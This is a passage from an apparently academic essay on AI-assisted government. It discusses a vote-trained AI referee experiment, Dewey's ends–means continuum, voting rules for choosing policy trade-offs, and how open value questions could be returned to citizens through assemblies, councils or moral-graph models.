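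The AI's rule won about 66 per cent of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 61 per cent against the libertarian one and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian one. In the most unequal games it got 47.4 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was too close to tell which one voters preferred. It also beat human referees by 63 per cent to 37. The researchers had trained the referees for about an hour and paid them for each vote they won.

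The winning rule was mostly liberal egalitarian, but it paid players almost nothing unless they contributed about half their coins. Nobody had told the AI how much total income to give up for equality. The players' votes settled that, which is a real achievement for the defender. Even so, Koster and colleagues made several choices that shaped what the votes could settle:

- *The options.* Players chose between two referees at a time, and the researchers picked the rivals. The referee could divide the common fund but could not touch the coins that players kept. No player could propose a rule or ask for a different game.
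- *The voters.* Everyone whom the rule affected had a vote, which is better than most governments manage. But the players were paid volunteers in Britain and the United States, and the researchers decided how many of them would be rich or poor.
- *The way of counting.* Every vote counted equally, however strongly the player felt. The AI's aim was to win votes, and the researchers chose that aim.

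Koster and colleagues acknowledge that such a method could favour a majority at a minority's expense. In their game the minority was the one rich player, who could defend himself by withholding his contributions. They trained another referee on virtual players who cared only about their own winnings, and in the unequal games it gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less. A poor minority usually can't defend itself this way, because the majority would lose little if the minority withdrew.

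In the simulations by Karten and colleagues, language-model workers could elect the planner. In one run with three workers, two kept electing each other, and the third was about 25 per cent worse off. Koster and colleagues suggest changing the AI's objective to protect minorities, much as laws do. That may be wise, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give that protection relative to votes.

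The experiment also supports the ends–means reply less well than it seems to. The players voted on ways of dividing money, which are means, after trying them. They never chose between equality and income in the abstract. If people form their weights partly by choosing, as Dewey thought, this may be a better method than asking for the weights first. But citizens who use it are judging policies, as they would if they voted on the poverty plans directly. Koster and colleagues present their method as a tool for developing policies, not a way for AI to govern, and would leave elected representatives in charge of putting the policies into practice.

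### A vote among models

WeBuildAI, the food donation project that Sætra mentions, gave people a more direct part in setting the rates. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with a service that matches donated food with organizations that can use it. The service has to trade efficiency against fairness, for example when the nearest recipient is not the neediest. Donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and the service's staff each helped build models of how they would make the match. The models' rankings of possible recipients then served as their builders' votes, which a Borda count combined into a recommendation.

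Participants could therefore disagree about the right exchange rate, and each could put a different one into a model, so they did not all have to accept a single formula. The people who run the process still have to decide which facts about a recipient a model may consider, whom to invite and how to combine the votes. They also have to decide how much say donors should have compared with the people who receive the food, which is another exchange rate.

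Bachmann and colleagues argue that collective control requires attention to every stage of building a system, beginning with whether anyone should build it for that purpose. By that standard, both projects opened one important stage to the people affected, which critics of AI government sometimes doubt is possible.

### Three ways to count the same voters

A country could combine these methods for its income tax. The machine would publish the frontier, and the citizens or their representatives would vote on which schedule to choose from it. Suppose 40 per cent of voters favour the light schedule, 25 per cent the middle one and 35 per cent the heavy one, and that everyone who favours the light or heavy schedule has the middle one as their second choice.

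If the schedule with the most first choices wins, the country gets the light one. If voters compare the schedules two at a time, the middle one beats the light one by 60 to 40 and the heavy one by 65 to 35. Suppose the country instead asks voters for weights, averages them and puts the average into the formula that adds the two goals. The supporters of the light schedule give productivity a weight of 0.6, those of the middle one 3/7 (about 0.429), and those of the heavy one 0.2. The average is about 0.417, just below 3/7, so the country gets the heavy schedule.

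The way of counting decides the result, as it did with the seven voters and the poverty plans, but some methods are better than others. The economist Duncan Black proved that when options lie along a line, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, the median voter's favourite can't lose a two-way vote. Here that is the middle schedule. A parliament could fix the median as its rule in advance, as a constitution fixes the rules for elections. So with only two goals, the defender can describe a way for citizens to set the rate that doesn't depend on anyone's secret choice of formula.

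The method becomes less reliable as the number of goals grows. If voters also care about privacy, clean air and leisure, the frontier is no longer a line, and there may be no option that wins every two-way vote. The frontier may also contain thousands of schedules, so someone has to choose which ones to put on the ballot. A government that offered only schedules with a productivity of 90 or more could hold a fair vote and still prevent voters from choosing the heavy schedule.

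## Revising the ends once the means are known

In the vote on tax schedules, the machine published its forecasts first, so citizens knew how much output or equality they would lose under each schedule before they chose. In the ends–means reply, citizens usually choose the goals first, and the machine then looks for ways to reach them. The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought that people who choose in that order do not yet know what they are choosing. His thesis, the *ends–means continuum*, is that nobody can judge the value of an end apart from the means to it and the further effects of reaching it. If he is right, a mandate with a clear formula, agreed limits and voted weights could still be a mistake, because the voters settled it too early.

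### How a wish becomes an aim

Dewey set out the thesis in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) and returned to it in *Theory of Valuation* (1939). He starts from the *end-in-view*, his term for a result that a person foresees and uses to decide what to do now. He suggests that people threw things before they had targets. They liked what some throws achieved, tried to achieve it again, and set up targets to guide their throws and make them more effective.

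It follows that people keep acting after they reach an end. When a sailor reaches the port he was heading for, he has to do something else, so his arrival both finishes one activity and begins another. Anyone who judges an end therefore has to consider what it will lead to.

People cannot have a real aim without some idea of the means. Someone who would like to fly but knows no way to do it has only a wish. Dewey says that flying became an aim after people had studied how birds stay up although they are heavier than air, and that electric light became one after Edison had studied sparks and other natural sources of light. Dewey (1964), an essay reprinted after his death, makes the same point about building a house. The builder's idea of the house, unlike the finished house, is a means of directing the work, and it is a good one only if the builder formed it by considering how to build.

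By this standard, "The schools shall improve pupils' learning" is closer to a wish than an aim. It becomes an aim when somebody works out the lessons, the staff and the money, which the ends–means reply leaves to the machine. So on Dewey's account, the machine would finish forming an end that the citizens had only begun to form. That may go too far, since a voter who wants less poverty can recognize success without knowing how the government achieved it, but she can't say whether she would want that success until she knows what it would require.

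### The walker and the burning house

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, drawing on Dewey's book *How We Think*, describes a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. At first she knows only that something has stopped her. She thinks of jumping across, then of making a bridge, and to test each idea she looks for facts, such as how far she can jump and whether there is a log nearby. The only log long enough is narrow at one end, and her balance is bad. She wonders whether reaching the lake is worth risking a serious fall, and then she sees a hungry-looking bear on the far side.

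The log makes the lake hard to reach, and the bear makes it dangerous to be there. Either could be a good reason to go home. Reaching the lake was only a provisional goal, and the facts she gathered while working out how to get there also helped her decide whether to go. An optimizer with "reach the lake" as its objective would use the same facts to find the safest crossing and then take it.

In *Theory of Valuation*, Dewey illustrates the point with a comic essay by Charles Lamb about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside. People touch the pigs, lick their scorched fingers and like the taste, and from then on they burn down a house whenever they want pork. Dewey argues that if an end's value were independent of the means, nothing about this would be absurd, because they wanted roast pork and got it. The absurdity appears only when someone considers the lost houses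 and other ways to cook.

A defender of the ends–means reply can fairly answer that the people in Lamb's story chose bad means, and that a superb machine would have invented the oven. But suppose no oven were possible, so that every meal of roast pork required burning down a house. Burning one would then be the best available means, but the sensible course would be to give up roast pork. A machine with a mandate for roast pork can find the cheapest house to burn, but it has no authority to decide that people should eat something else.

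### Weights that change in the shop

Dewey applies the same reasoning to the weights people give their goals. In an example from his essay on judgments of practice, a man shopping for a suit usually cares more about cheapness and durability than about style, but he needs this suit for job interviews that could lead to much better pay. Suppose the shop has two suits, which he would score out of ten as follows.

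| Suit | Cheapness | Durability | Style | Total with usual weights (40, 40, 20) | Total with interview weights (20, 10, 70) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 9 | 8 | 3 | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| Smart | 4 | 6 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.7 |

He buys the plain suit if he uses his usual weights, and the smart one if he uses weights appropriate to an interview. He could also reason that he will need the suit only once, because his tastes will change when he is richer, and so ignore durability.

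Dewey accepts that the man walks into the shop with preferences. *Human Nature and Conduct* calls it "a great error" to think otherwise and says that people have to deliberate because they have too many preferences, which conflict. But Dewey thinks that the weights from earlier purchases can't settle this one, and that the man has to work them out again with the actual suits in front of him and their use in mind.

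An economist might answer that the man's deeper priorities never changed. He wanted a good income and an easy life all along, and learning about the interviews only changed how much weight cheapness and style should get in serving those priorities. A machine that knew them could have worked out the new weights for him. This seems right for suits, but Dewey argues that some choices also change the deeper priorities. Choosing between becoming a merchant and becoming a teacher, he writes in *Human Nature and Conduct*, settles "what kind of person one is to become". No earlier set of weights can fully govern such a choice, because the person will later judge it with habits and tastes that it helped to form.

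Governments make choices of both kinds. A city can rely on last year's weights when it buys paper, but if it rebuilds itself around cars, it will have different residents in thirty years, with different ideas about what a street is for. Today's voters can't consult them.

### Two votes with different winners

Much of the argument holds even if people's weights never change. Suppose the city has money and staff for only one transport project, and the ballot offers two goals, quicker journeys across the city and punctual buses. Suppose also that all voters have the same values. Considering the goals alone, they value quicker journeys at 10 and punctual buses at 6. The best way to make journeys quicker is to build a road through an old neighbourhood, and the lost homes, noise and expense count for 8 against it on the same scale. Punctual buses need only their own lanes, which count for 1 against.

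| Goal | Value of the goal | Cost of the best means | Value of the package |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quicker journeys | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Punctual buses | 6 | 1 | 5 |

Voters unanimously choose quicker journeys when they vote on goals, but they unanimously choose the buses when they vote on packages, each made up of a goal and the means to it. Nobody has changed their mind or made a mistake, and the paradoxes of majority rule play no part because everybody agrees. The machine has also found the cheapest road possible. Yet by voting on goals, the city gets 2 when it could have had 5. If the best road had cost 12, that choice would have left every voter worse off than no project.

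A better machine might make the vote on goals come out right. Suppose it designs a tunnel that costs only 3. Quicker journeys are then worth a net 7, more than the 5 for the buses, so the voters chose correctly, though by luck. Quicker journeys should win whenever they cost less than 5. If the machine could make every means free, the two votes would always agree.

But the same skill at finding means changes which goals are worth considering. *Human Nature and Conduct* observes that every advance in natural science makes new aims possible. A superb machine would keep finding ways to achieve goals that nobody had put on the ballot because they seemed out of reach, such as a harbour clean enough to swim in. The more means it finds, the sooner the citizens' list of goals goes out of date.

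Voting on packages doesn't fully solve the problem. In the example, every voter bears the same share of the cost. Suppose instead that the city has 100 voters and the whole cost of the road falls on the 20 who live in its path, each of whom loses 40. The average cost is still 8. The other 80 compare 10 for the road with 5 for the buses and vote for the road, which wins easily although the buses are better on average. Showing people the means protects them from costs they would bear themselves or would care about on someone else's behalf. It does little for a minority whose losses the majority ignores, so the city also needs limits like those a side constraint sets.

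### When it is safe to choose the goal first

The example also gives the condition under which a vote on goals does no harm. Let v₁ and v₂ be the values of two goals, with the larger first, and let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of the best means to each. The two votes have the same winner when:

v₁ − v₂ > c₁ − c₂

In the transport vote, the goals differ in value by 4 and their means differ in cost by 7, so the winner changes once voters count the cost. Choosing ends first is safe when the ranking of the ends doesn't depend on the means. If voters disagree about the figures, this has to be true for enough of them that the same goal still wins.

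Citizens can rank their goals before they know the means more often than Dewey's examples suggest. Two goals may need much the same means, as when a council chooses which of two similar bridges to repair first. Or one goal may matter so much that no plausible difference in cost could change the ranking. If a water main bursts, the city can decide to restore the supply before anyone has compared methods of repair.

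Voters can rely on the condition without knowing the exact costs, as long as they know a ceiling. If they can be confident that every method the machine may use costs between 0 and 3, they can safely choose any goal that leads by 4, because the costs of two goals can't differ by more than 3. A list of forbidden methods and a cap on spending would help to keep costs under a ceiling. Such limits protect rights, and they also make it safer to choose goals early.

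But the condition often fails for the goals that divide electorates. People who campaign for lower taxes, cleaner air or better schools are usually arguing about what it would take to get them. Jason Brennan's objection to values-only voting applies to goals like these.

The sum should also include the further effects of reaching a goal. A new road may fill with extra traffic until journeys are nearly as slow as before. If this later loses the city 4 of the 10 points, the road is worth 6 − 8 = −2, even leaving out the tunnel's rival. The voters who asked for quicker journeys would have had them for only a few years.

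### Writing the costs into the objective

A defender can make the strong reply that if the vote on goals goes wrong because it leaves out costs, voters should include the costs in the objective. They could tell the machine to maximize the value of the goal minus the cost of the means. It would then choose the buses, and would switch to the tunnel if the tunnel became cheap enough. Nobody would have to revise the goal, because the instructions would already account for changes in cost.

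The reply is formally correct. Anyone who can rank every package consistently can give that ranking to a machine, whatever the packages contain. The reply also works in practice for familiar drawbacks that people weigh at a stable rate, such as expense or minutes of delay. A city that knows how much it will pay to save a minute can put that figure in the specification and leave the choice between traffic lights and roundabouts to the machine for years.

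However, the reply gives citizens the trade-offs that Christiano's scheme assigned to them, since they must now decide how many homes a quicker journey is worth. Even five goals with twenty methods each make 100 packages, or 4,950 pairs for voters to compare. A formula avoids these comparisons only if someone can state the exchange rates between goals.

Subtracting a cost also assumes that the goal is worth the same whichever way the city reaches it. This is true of some means, such as scaffolding, which comes down without changing the finished house. Critics complain that Dewey neglects such external means, and they are right that many exist. But other means become part of the result, as bricks become part of a wall. If a school raises its pupils' scores by frightening them, the fear becomes part of what they learn, so the education is different. The figure of 10 for a goal may therefore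 depend on the method, and voters would have to value the goal and the method together.

A city can most safely leave external means to a machine, but even an external means like scaffolding matters if it closes a street for two years.

Voters writing the objective in advance must still decide how much weight to give drawbacks they have never had to consider, including those of methods nobody has invented yet. If they already have such weights in mind, a patient questioner could draw them out. But if Dewey is right that people form them partly by facing the choice, there is nothing to write down yet. Both are probably true of different drawbacks. People know roughly what they think about taxes and noise, but have no settled view about letting software read their children's moods.

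### What Dewey doesn't overturn

Dewey doubted the distinction between things that are good in themselves and things that are good only for their effects. Festenstein, in *Does Dewey have an "epistemic argument" for democracy?*, explains that Dewey accepted it as a convenience within a particular problem. If your bicycle breaks on the way to work, it makes sense to treat getting to work as the end and fixing the bicycle as the means. But you could also ask whether the job is worth having.

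Critics reply that none of this shows the distinction is mistaken, and they have the stronger argument. People listen to music for its own sake but go to the dentist for the sake of their teeth. Someone who gives up a concert because the ticket costs too much hasn't discovered that music is good only for its effects. In the transport vote, quicker journeys are still worth 10 after the voters learn about the road, but its drawbacks affect whether the voters should pursue them.

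The critics also accuse Dewey of confusing a goal with the plan for reaching it. The walker may plan to jump, then decide to use a log, but she wants to reach the lake throughout. Her plan can become more definite even if her goal was never vague. They also object to any suggestion that means must resemble the ends they produce, since a painful operation can give someone a life without pain.

These objections defeat the claim that means and ends are fundamentally the same kind of thing, but the transport vote example does not depend on that claim. It assigns separate numbers to the value of the goal and the cost of the means, which respects the distinction the critics defend, and voting on goals still leads to the wrong project. Knowing what is valuable is not enough for a government to decide what to pursue.

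If people judge every end by its consequences, they need some standard for judging those consequences, and that standard would seem to be an end they do not revise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey agrees that some things have to stay fixed while a person deliberates. The walker doesn't question her wish to avoid injury while she looks at the log, but she could question it another day, perhaps if avoiding risk had made her life dull. Dewey rejects only ends that nobody may ever question, so people can hold a goal fixed for a while and work towards it.

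### Officials who keep specifying ends

The philosopher Henry Richardson turned Dewey's idea into an account of how people, and then governments, can reason about their ends. In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) he argues that people can do this without measuring all their ends on one scale. They do it mostly by *specifying* an end, which means adding details about what it requires, when, and for whom. Someone who wants to be both a good parent and a good doctor may first take good parenting to mean being home every evening. When hospital work makes that impossible, she may decide that it means never missing anything that matters to the child. She has revised her end without abandoning it, and she can judge the new version by how well it fits with everything else she accepts on reflection.

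In *Democratic Autonomy* (2002), Richardson extends this to public administration. Legislatures write vague laws with conflicting aims, so the officials who carry them out can't confine themselves to choosing means. Suppose a law tells an agency to provide decent homes for poor families, and the agency finds that the cheapest sound houses are two hours from any job. It now has to decide whether a home can be decent if nobody who lives there can get to work. The legislature may never have considered that question, which came up only because the officials had begun looking for sites.

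Richardson calls the danger here bureaucratic domination. Officials who decide the public's aims without authority from the public, and without having to answer for it, hold arbitrary power over citizens. He thinks agencies must still reason about ends to do their work, but he wants them to do it in public and through procedures that citizens can accept as democratic.

If the agency replaced its planners with an optimizer, it could fix the meaning of "decent" at the start. The machine would then build soundly constructed houses two hours from any job, because the specification doesn't rule them out. If the agency instead let the machine refine the meaning as it learned more, the machine would be choosing ends. The only way to avoid both problems is for somebody with authority to reconsider the word "decent" when the machine's search shows what the current meaning allows. The machine can help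 a great deal by reporting that the cheapest sites are remote and what nearer ones would cost.

A weakness of Richardson's idea is that specifying an end can be hard to tell apart from substituting a new one. An agency that takes "decent" to mean "within an hour of a job" is plausibly spelling out what the legislature wanted, but one that takes it to mean "on land the city wishes to sell" has replaced the legislature's goal with another. Most cases fall in between, and officials will tend to believe that their own readings only make the law more precise. An arrangement that leaves specification to administrators therefore needs some outside check on them, even when they are sincere.

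### Where the shoe pinches

A remark in Dewey's *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) also seems to support the ends–means reply. He wrote that the person who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it. This looks like a division of labour in which citizens say what is wrong and experts put it right, and a machine could take the experts' place.

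The reply needs a wearer who states a goal and then leaves, but the wearer in the remark finds out where the shoe pinches by wearing it, and then goes back to the shoemaker. Her knowledge comes from living with means that someone else chose, so a mandate that a city votes on before anything exists can't contain it.

Dewey used the remark against the journalist Walter Lippmann, who wanted to leave government to well-informed administrators. As Festenstein reconstructs the argument, administrators who form a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve, so they fail by their own standard. Even a crude democracy does some good by forcing them to consult and persuade people.

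Festenstein notices a gap in this argument. If participation is only a way of finding out what people need, then in principle another method could replace it. Sensors in the shoe, for example, could locate the pressure more exactly than the wearer can describe it, and a machine with enough data might predict where a new policy would hurt before anyone felt it. If the machine is excellent at prediction, this part of Dewey's case against rule by experts is much weaker.

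The argument that the wearer knows best whether the shoe pinches keeps some of its force even if a machine can detect the pinch. A dancer may know that her shoes pinch and still prefer them to comfortable ones. Measuring the pressure doesn't settle whether it is worth bearing, and even if a machine could predict her answer, she would have no say in the matter unless someone asked her.

Festenstein thinks that Dewey offered several arguments, and that the one about administrators is misleading on its own. Dewey thought that privilege narrows people's outlook and gives them a motive to blame the poor for their poverty. A machine has no privileges to protect, although the company that owns it may. Dewey also thought that inquiry goes well only when anyone can challenge its assumptions. Finally, he held a democratic ideal in which each person shares in the control of social affairs. The argument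 from this ideal doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance, so making the machine more skilled could not answer it. But it persuades only people who share the ideal, as Dewey seems to have accepted.

Dewey's ideal is also more demanding than the ends–means reply allows. In *Ethics*, which he wrote with James Tufts, Dewey says that there can be no common good without people's active cooperation "both in forming aims and in carrying them out". If a city's residents choose the aims and leave a machine to carry them out, they cooperate only in forming them. Someone with two jobs might prefer that, and the reply's defenders can fairly ask why everyone should share Dewey's enthusiasm for taking part.

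### Does Dewey depoliticize politics himself?

An opponent could turn the depoliticization charge against Dewey. If citizens revise their ends by studying consequences, politics begins to resemble scientific research, and the people best at studying consequences should presumably run it. The political theorist Nadia Urbinati makes a similar charge against epistemic democrats, who defend democracy for making good use of what many people know. She says they depoliticize democracy by treating it as "a chapter in the search for truth".

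Festenstein defends Dewey by pointing out how much conflict his account of inquiry contains. Dewey wrote that without conflicting interests there would be no social problems. He supported the Pullman railway workers' strike of 1894 and described powerful groups that control public opinion through propaganda. He expected people to go on disagreeing about which policy to try even after the best possible inquiry. He thought inquiry brings conflict into the open, where people can judge the competing claims, and helps keep it from becoming violent. Festenstein adds that inquiry does not by itself resolve the clash of interests.

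This is a good defence of Dewey, but it doesn't help a defender of AI government. The disagreements Dewey expected to last were about which policy to try, and the ends–means reply takes that question away from citizens. If a machine studied consequences brilliantly but nobody could argue about its choice of policy, the city would have experimental inquiry without the open conflict that Festenstein relies on.

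### What the continuum proves

Dewey's argument allows some division of labour between choosing ends and finding means. *Human Nature and Conduct* distinguishes a narrow use of reason, which holds an end fixed and looks only for means, from a wide use, which treats the end as tentative. A man who has decided to go for a walk can sensibly reason in the narrow way and just compare paths. An investor can calculate which bond to buy because he decided earlier to be an investor. But if the man is wondering whether to walk or to stay with a friend who is confined at home, comparing paths won't help him.

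An optimizer is a tool for the narrow use of reason, finding means to a given end, and on Dewey's account it may do that very well. The trouble starts if nobody takes up the wide use, which includes revising the end itself. Dewey says that deliberation is irrational to the degree that a fixed end distorts people's view of the consequences (*Human Nature and Conduct*). He thought this was the ordinary vice of politicians and executives, who fasten on one result they want and overlook the rest. An optimizer works this way by design, because it gives no weight to a side effect that its specification leaves out, even if the forecast of that effect is perfect.

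Dewey's continuum of ends and means shows that it is unsafe to fix ends once and for all. *Human Nature and Conduct* says that even the wisest decision has to be adapted again in unforeseen conditions. Critics of AI government sometimes want a stronger conclusion from Dewey, but his argument permits citizens to set a goal, leave a machine to pursue it for a time, and reconsider when they see what the pursuit involves. The usual form of the ends–means reply cannot accommodate this reconsideration, because it treats the citizens' work as finished once they have voted.

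Revision can also be dangerous. If the city reconsiders a limit, such as the one on wrongful refusals, whenever it becomes harder to keep, the limit protects people only while it is easy to keep. Dewey would count the damage to trust among the consequences, just as he argues that a lie told to save someone's soul still has the usual bad effects of lying. That is a reason to be slow to revise a limit, though a Nozickian would want a firmer limit. The city can make limits harder to change than goals, so that a majority could drop the road in a month but would need several years to loosen the limit on refusals.

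A further difficulty is that if citizens reconsider their goals in light of the drawbacks, the machine that reports those drawbacks gains influence over the goals. In the transport vote, the result depends on whether the drawbacks of quicker journeys come to more or less than 5. A report that leaves out the noise might bring the figure down from 8 to 4 and reverse the result, even if every number in it were accurate. The assumption that the machine is excellent at finding means guarantees that its forecasts are good, but not that they cover everything the people living beside the road would mention.

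## Returning the open choices to citizens

A defender of the ends–means reply can drop the claim that citizens finish their work when they vote. In a repaired version of the reply, the machine still finds the means, but it returns to citizens every open question of value whose answer would change its plan. Citizens then spend time only on those questions, and they see the rival plans before they answer, which partly answers Dewey's case for revising ends.

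The procedure runs as follows:

1. Whoever writes the specification keeps a record of every completion.
2. For each completion, they list the alternatives that citizens could reasonably accept.
3. The machine looks for the best plan under every combination of alternatives.
4. If one plan comes out best, or ties for best, under all of them, the machine carries it out. Otherwise the city puts the question to citizens, along with the rival plans.

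Bachmann and colleagues, who want the public to have a say at every stage of building an AI system, offer a template for the record. Their list includes the objective, what data the builders collect, how they label it and what kind of model they choose. Even choices that look purely technical can matter. If the city's machine learned to forecast incomes from tax returns, it will have little data on people who don't file, who may include many of the poorest. A record that covered only the objective would not show this gap.

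Five open points with three acceptable answers each make 243 specifications. No citizen would read the 243 resulting plans, but a machine can produce them all and report which of the five points ever change the result.

### Rankings with gaps

Amartya Sen has long argued that a ranking can be useful even if it has gaps. He would rank one option above another when several defensible standards all do so, and leave the pair unranked when the standards disagree. Mathematicians call the result a *partial ordering*. In *The importance of incompleteness*, Sen examines why theories of social choice should allow such gaps and what they imply for ethics and justice. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) also counted the assessment of poverty as a social choice problem, so for him choosing a poverty measure belongs to the same field as combining votes.

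The economist A. B. Atkinson took a similar approach to poverty statistics. Official figures showed poverty rising in the United States and Britain between the 1970s and the 1980s, and sceptics criticized the methods behind them. In *On the Measurement of Poverty*, Atkinson (1987) replied that people bring different judgements to measuring poverty, and that statisticians need to recognize those differences explicitly. To do so, he recommended using *dominance conditions*, which show when a whole family of measures will rank two situations the same way.

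A simple condition of this kind compares how many people would fall below a given income under each plan, for every income up to the highest poverty line anyone would defend. If one plan never has more people below the mark and sometimes has fewer, it is at least as good on all three of the city's measures. It is also at least as good on any other measure that adds up a score for each poor person and never raises the score when that person gains money. This is because, if the residents stood in a row from poorest to richest under each plan, the person at each place would have at least as much money under the better plan.

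None of the city's three plans passes this test against the others. Power 0 favours plan A, which lifts the 10,000 people on £90 to the poverty line. Power 2 favours plan C, which raises everyone to £91.67, and power 1 ranks all three equally. The city therefore has to put the choice to its citizens. But on every measure each plan does at least as well as leaving the money unspent, and on at least two it does better, so the machine can rule out doing nothing without a vote. Sen has used the story of Buridan's ass, which starved because it couldn't decide which of two haystacks was better. The city needs a rule for the weeks before citizens answer, such as repeating last year's plan, and any such rule will favour somebody.

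Suppose the machine finds another plan, D. Many poor residents have never claimed national benefits they are entitled to, and the city can spend the whole £100,000 a week on an advice office that gets them their money. The office works only at full size. The machine forecasts that it would bring everybody to the line except 1,500 people, who would have £90. Plan D scores 1,500, 150 and 15 under powers 0, 1 and 2, while the best scores among the other plans are 2,000, 1,000 and 83.3. The measures that disagreed about A and C all rank D first, so the machine can open the office without asking anyone which measure is right.

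The gaps in a mandate can also depend on one another. Suppose the advisers need to see tax records, and the city has banned surveillance without saying whether this counts. If citizens allow it, plan D wins and nobody has to choose a power. If they refuse, plan D drops out and the power matters again. The city should therefore ask citizens about the records first. A machine that tested one gap at a time and assumed access to the records would report that the choice of power made no difference.

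The test also needs a margin. Two plans will rarely match in every detail, and the difference between a grant of £41.67 and one of £41.70 is too small to need a vote. Somebody has to decide how large a difference must be before it goes back to citizens, and that decision should be on the record too.

### Who decides what is reasonable

The outcome now depends on the list of acceptable alternatives. Among the city's first three plans, without the advice office, plan C ties for best under power 1 and wins under power 2. If the list leaves out the head count, only those two measures remain, so the machine carries out plan C without a vote. If the list leaves out power 2 instead, plan A goes ahead for the same reason. An economist might strike out the head count in good faith, because it ignores how poor each person is. A minister might strike out power 2 because it is hard to explain on television.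 In either case the machine would truthfully report that no listed measure ranked another plan higher.

A list that is too long causes the opposite trouble, because the machine would rarely find a plan that wins under every view on it. For example, under any power above about 11.4, plan C beats the advice office, because plan C's poorest residents have £91.67 and the office would leave some people on £90. Someone who cares almost entirely about the worst-off, which is a defensible priority, would choose such a power.

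Steingrüber and Baum describe two problems for democratic control of AI in general. First, any democratic procedure rests on assumptions, for instance that votes should be equal or that discussion should include everyone, and some of the people it affects may reasonably reject them. They call this a bootstrapping problem, since the procedure meant to justify the result needs a justification of its own. They also worry that whatever everyone can accept will not be enough to regulate an AI system, and that anyone who adds to it would again be imposing values on others.

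Defenders of the reply don't think these objections are decisive, and the city has a partial answer to each. A list that is too short takes a choice away from people who may never find out, which is worse than the unnecessary vote caused by a list that is too long. The city should therefore prefer long lists and let outsiders add to them. For example, any tenth of the council or any 2,000 residents could add an alternative, and the machine would have to run it. The city would still have to choose those thresholds, as it chooses the rules for its elections. This won't satisfy a resident who rejects majority rule altogether, but it would keep whoever drew up the first list from having the final say on it.

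### Where to send the question

A city could send the choice between plans A, B and C to several places.

In a *referendum*, everyone can see that the public decided. But voters can't amend the options, and a city can hold only a few referendums a year before people stop reading the leaflets. So referendums suit large questions that rarely come up, such as whether welfare officials may see tax records.

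A *legislature*, or here the city council, can amend a plan and consider it together with the taxes that pay for it. Councillors answer for their choices at elections, but voters judge them on everything at once, so a councillor may never gain or lose a vote over the choice of power.

Citizens' assemblies bring together a cross-section of the public, usually between 50 and 200 people, to hear evidence and make recommendations. According to Revel and Pénigaud, an assembly may meet on several weekends over as long as nine months, and its members come to see themselves as a group with a common purpose and responsibility for its proposals. They add that this sense of unity can also produce conformity, and that only about 8 to 13 per cent of the people invited agree to come.

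The city could also set up an *authorized body with review*, such as a poverty board that answers within a week and publishes its reasons. The council could overturn any answer, but it might never review them, and its power to revise them would go unused. A rule that the board's answers lapse after two years unless the council renews them would force somebody to review them.

These can work together. The board might make small choices that are easy to reverse, while the council or an assembly makes those that determine who gets help, and a referendum sets a limit that the city wants to be hard to change.

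### Counting the days

Suppose the city's machine runs 40 programmes, and each raises six questions a year on which citizens could reasonably disagree. If the agreement test settles three quarters of these 240 questions, 60 go back to citizens each year.

An assembly that meets for ten weekends has 20 days. If its members spend one day learning about each question and another arguing about it, they can answer ten. The city then needs six assemblies a year to answer all 60. If each assembly has 100 members and one in ten people accepts the invitation, the city has to invite about 6,000 people. Without the test, it would need 24 assemblies and 24,000 invitations.

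AI could save some of that time. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) propose that language models translate, summarize long debates and help people put their views into words. But they also argue that deliberation loses its value if people rush to understand opponents and change their own minds. If AI halved the day of learning but didn't shorten the day of argument, an assembly could answer 13 questions instead of ten, and the city would need five assemblies.

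A large city could find 500 or 600 willing people a year, but the attention of everybody else is scarcer. With sixty decisions a year, more than one a week, most residents will hear of two or three. Separate assemblies may also contradict one another. One might act as if avoiding a wrongful refusal of a grant were worth £20 a week, while another, dealing with housing, put the figure at £80. Somebody would have to notice the difference and decide whether it was deliberate.

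### A model of what citizens value

The best argument for letting a model answer on citizens' behalf is that their attention is limited. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) expect AI systems to act much faster than human regulators can respond, and look for democratic institutions that could keep up.

Proponents of *thick models of value* object to the usual ways of telling a machine what people want. A list of preferences records that someone chose one thing over another but not why, so a person who can't stop scrolling looks the same as one who values the company they find online. A written principle such as "be helpful" doesn't specify what helping means when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A thick model instead sets conditions on what may count as a value and records the reasons behind each value and its links with others, without specifying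 which values are right.

Their main example is the *moral graph*, which Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A participant may begin with a preference like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". The model then asks what the participant would pay attention to in choosing a reply, and the answer might be whether the girl can consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by following one such value instead of another in that situation. These judgements link the values in a graph, and an algorithm uses the links to identify the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value wasn't among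 those chosen.

Edelman and colleagues suggest that such graphs could guide AI representatives, which would work out how their constituents' values apply to new situations without polling anyone. If a company's AI planned infrastructure that affected millions of people, these representatives might negotiate limits on it in real time. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical" and don't settle how the representatives could stay legitimate when they act too fast for humans to oversee.

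The idea does help with methods that voters never foresaw, such as the mood-reading software. Parents may well have said that a child needs room to make mistakes without being watched, and a model that contained this value and the reasons for it could flag the software before any school installed it.

A graph of this kind is less helpful with amounts. Residents might agree that it is wiser to attend to who is going hungry than to how many people cross a line, and that would count against plan A. But the city couldn't use the graph to decide whether to cap wrongful refusals at 1 per cent or at 5.

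The conditions on what counts as a value are themselves completions. Edelman and colleagues treat "follow Biblical teachings" as a blanket ideological statement that the interview should look beneath. Some believers would say that it is exactly what they value, and that a paraphrase about faith and conscience describes someone else's values. The 89 per cent is encouraging, but those participants were judging a non-binding exercise, and accepting a law is harder.

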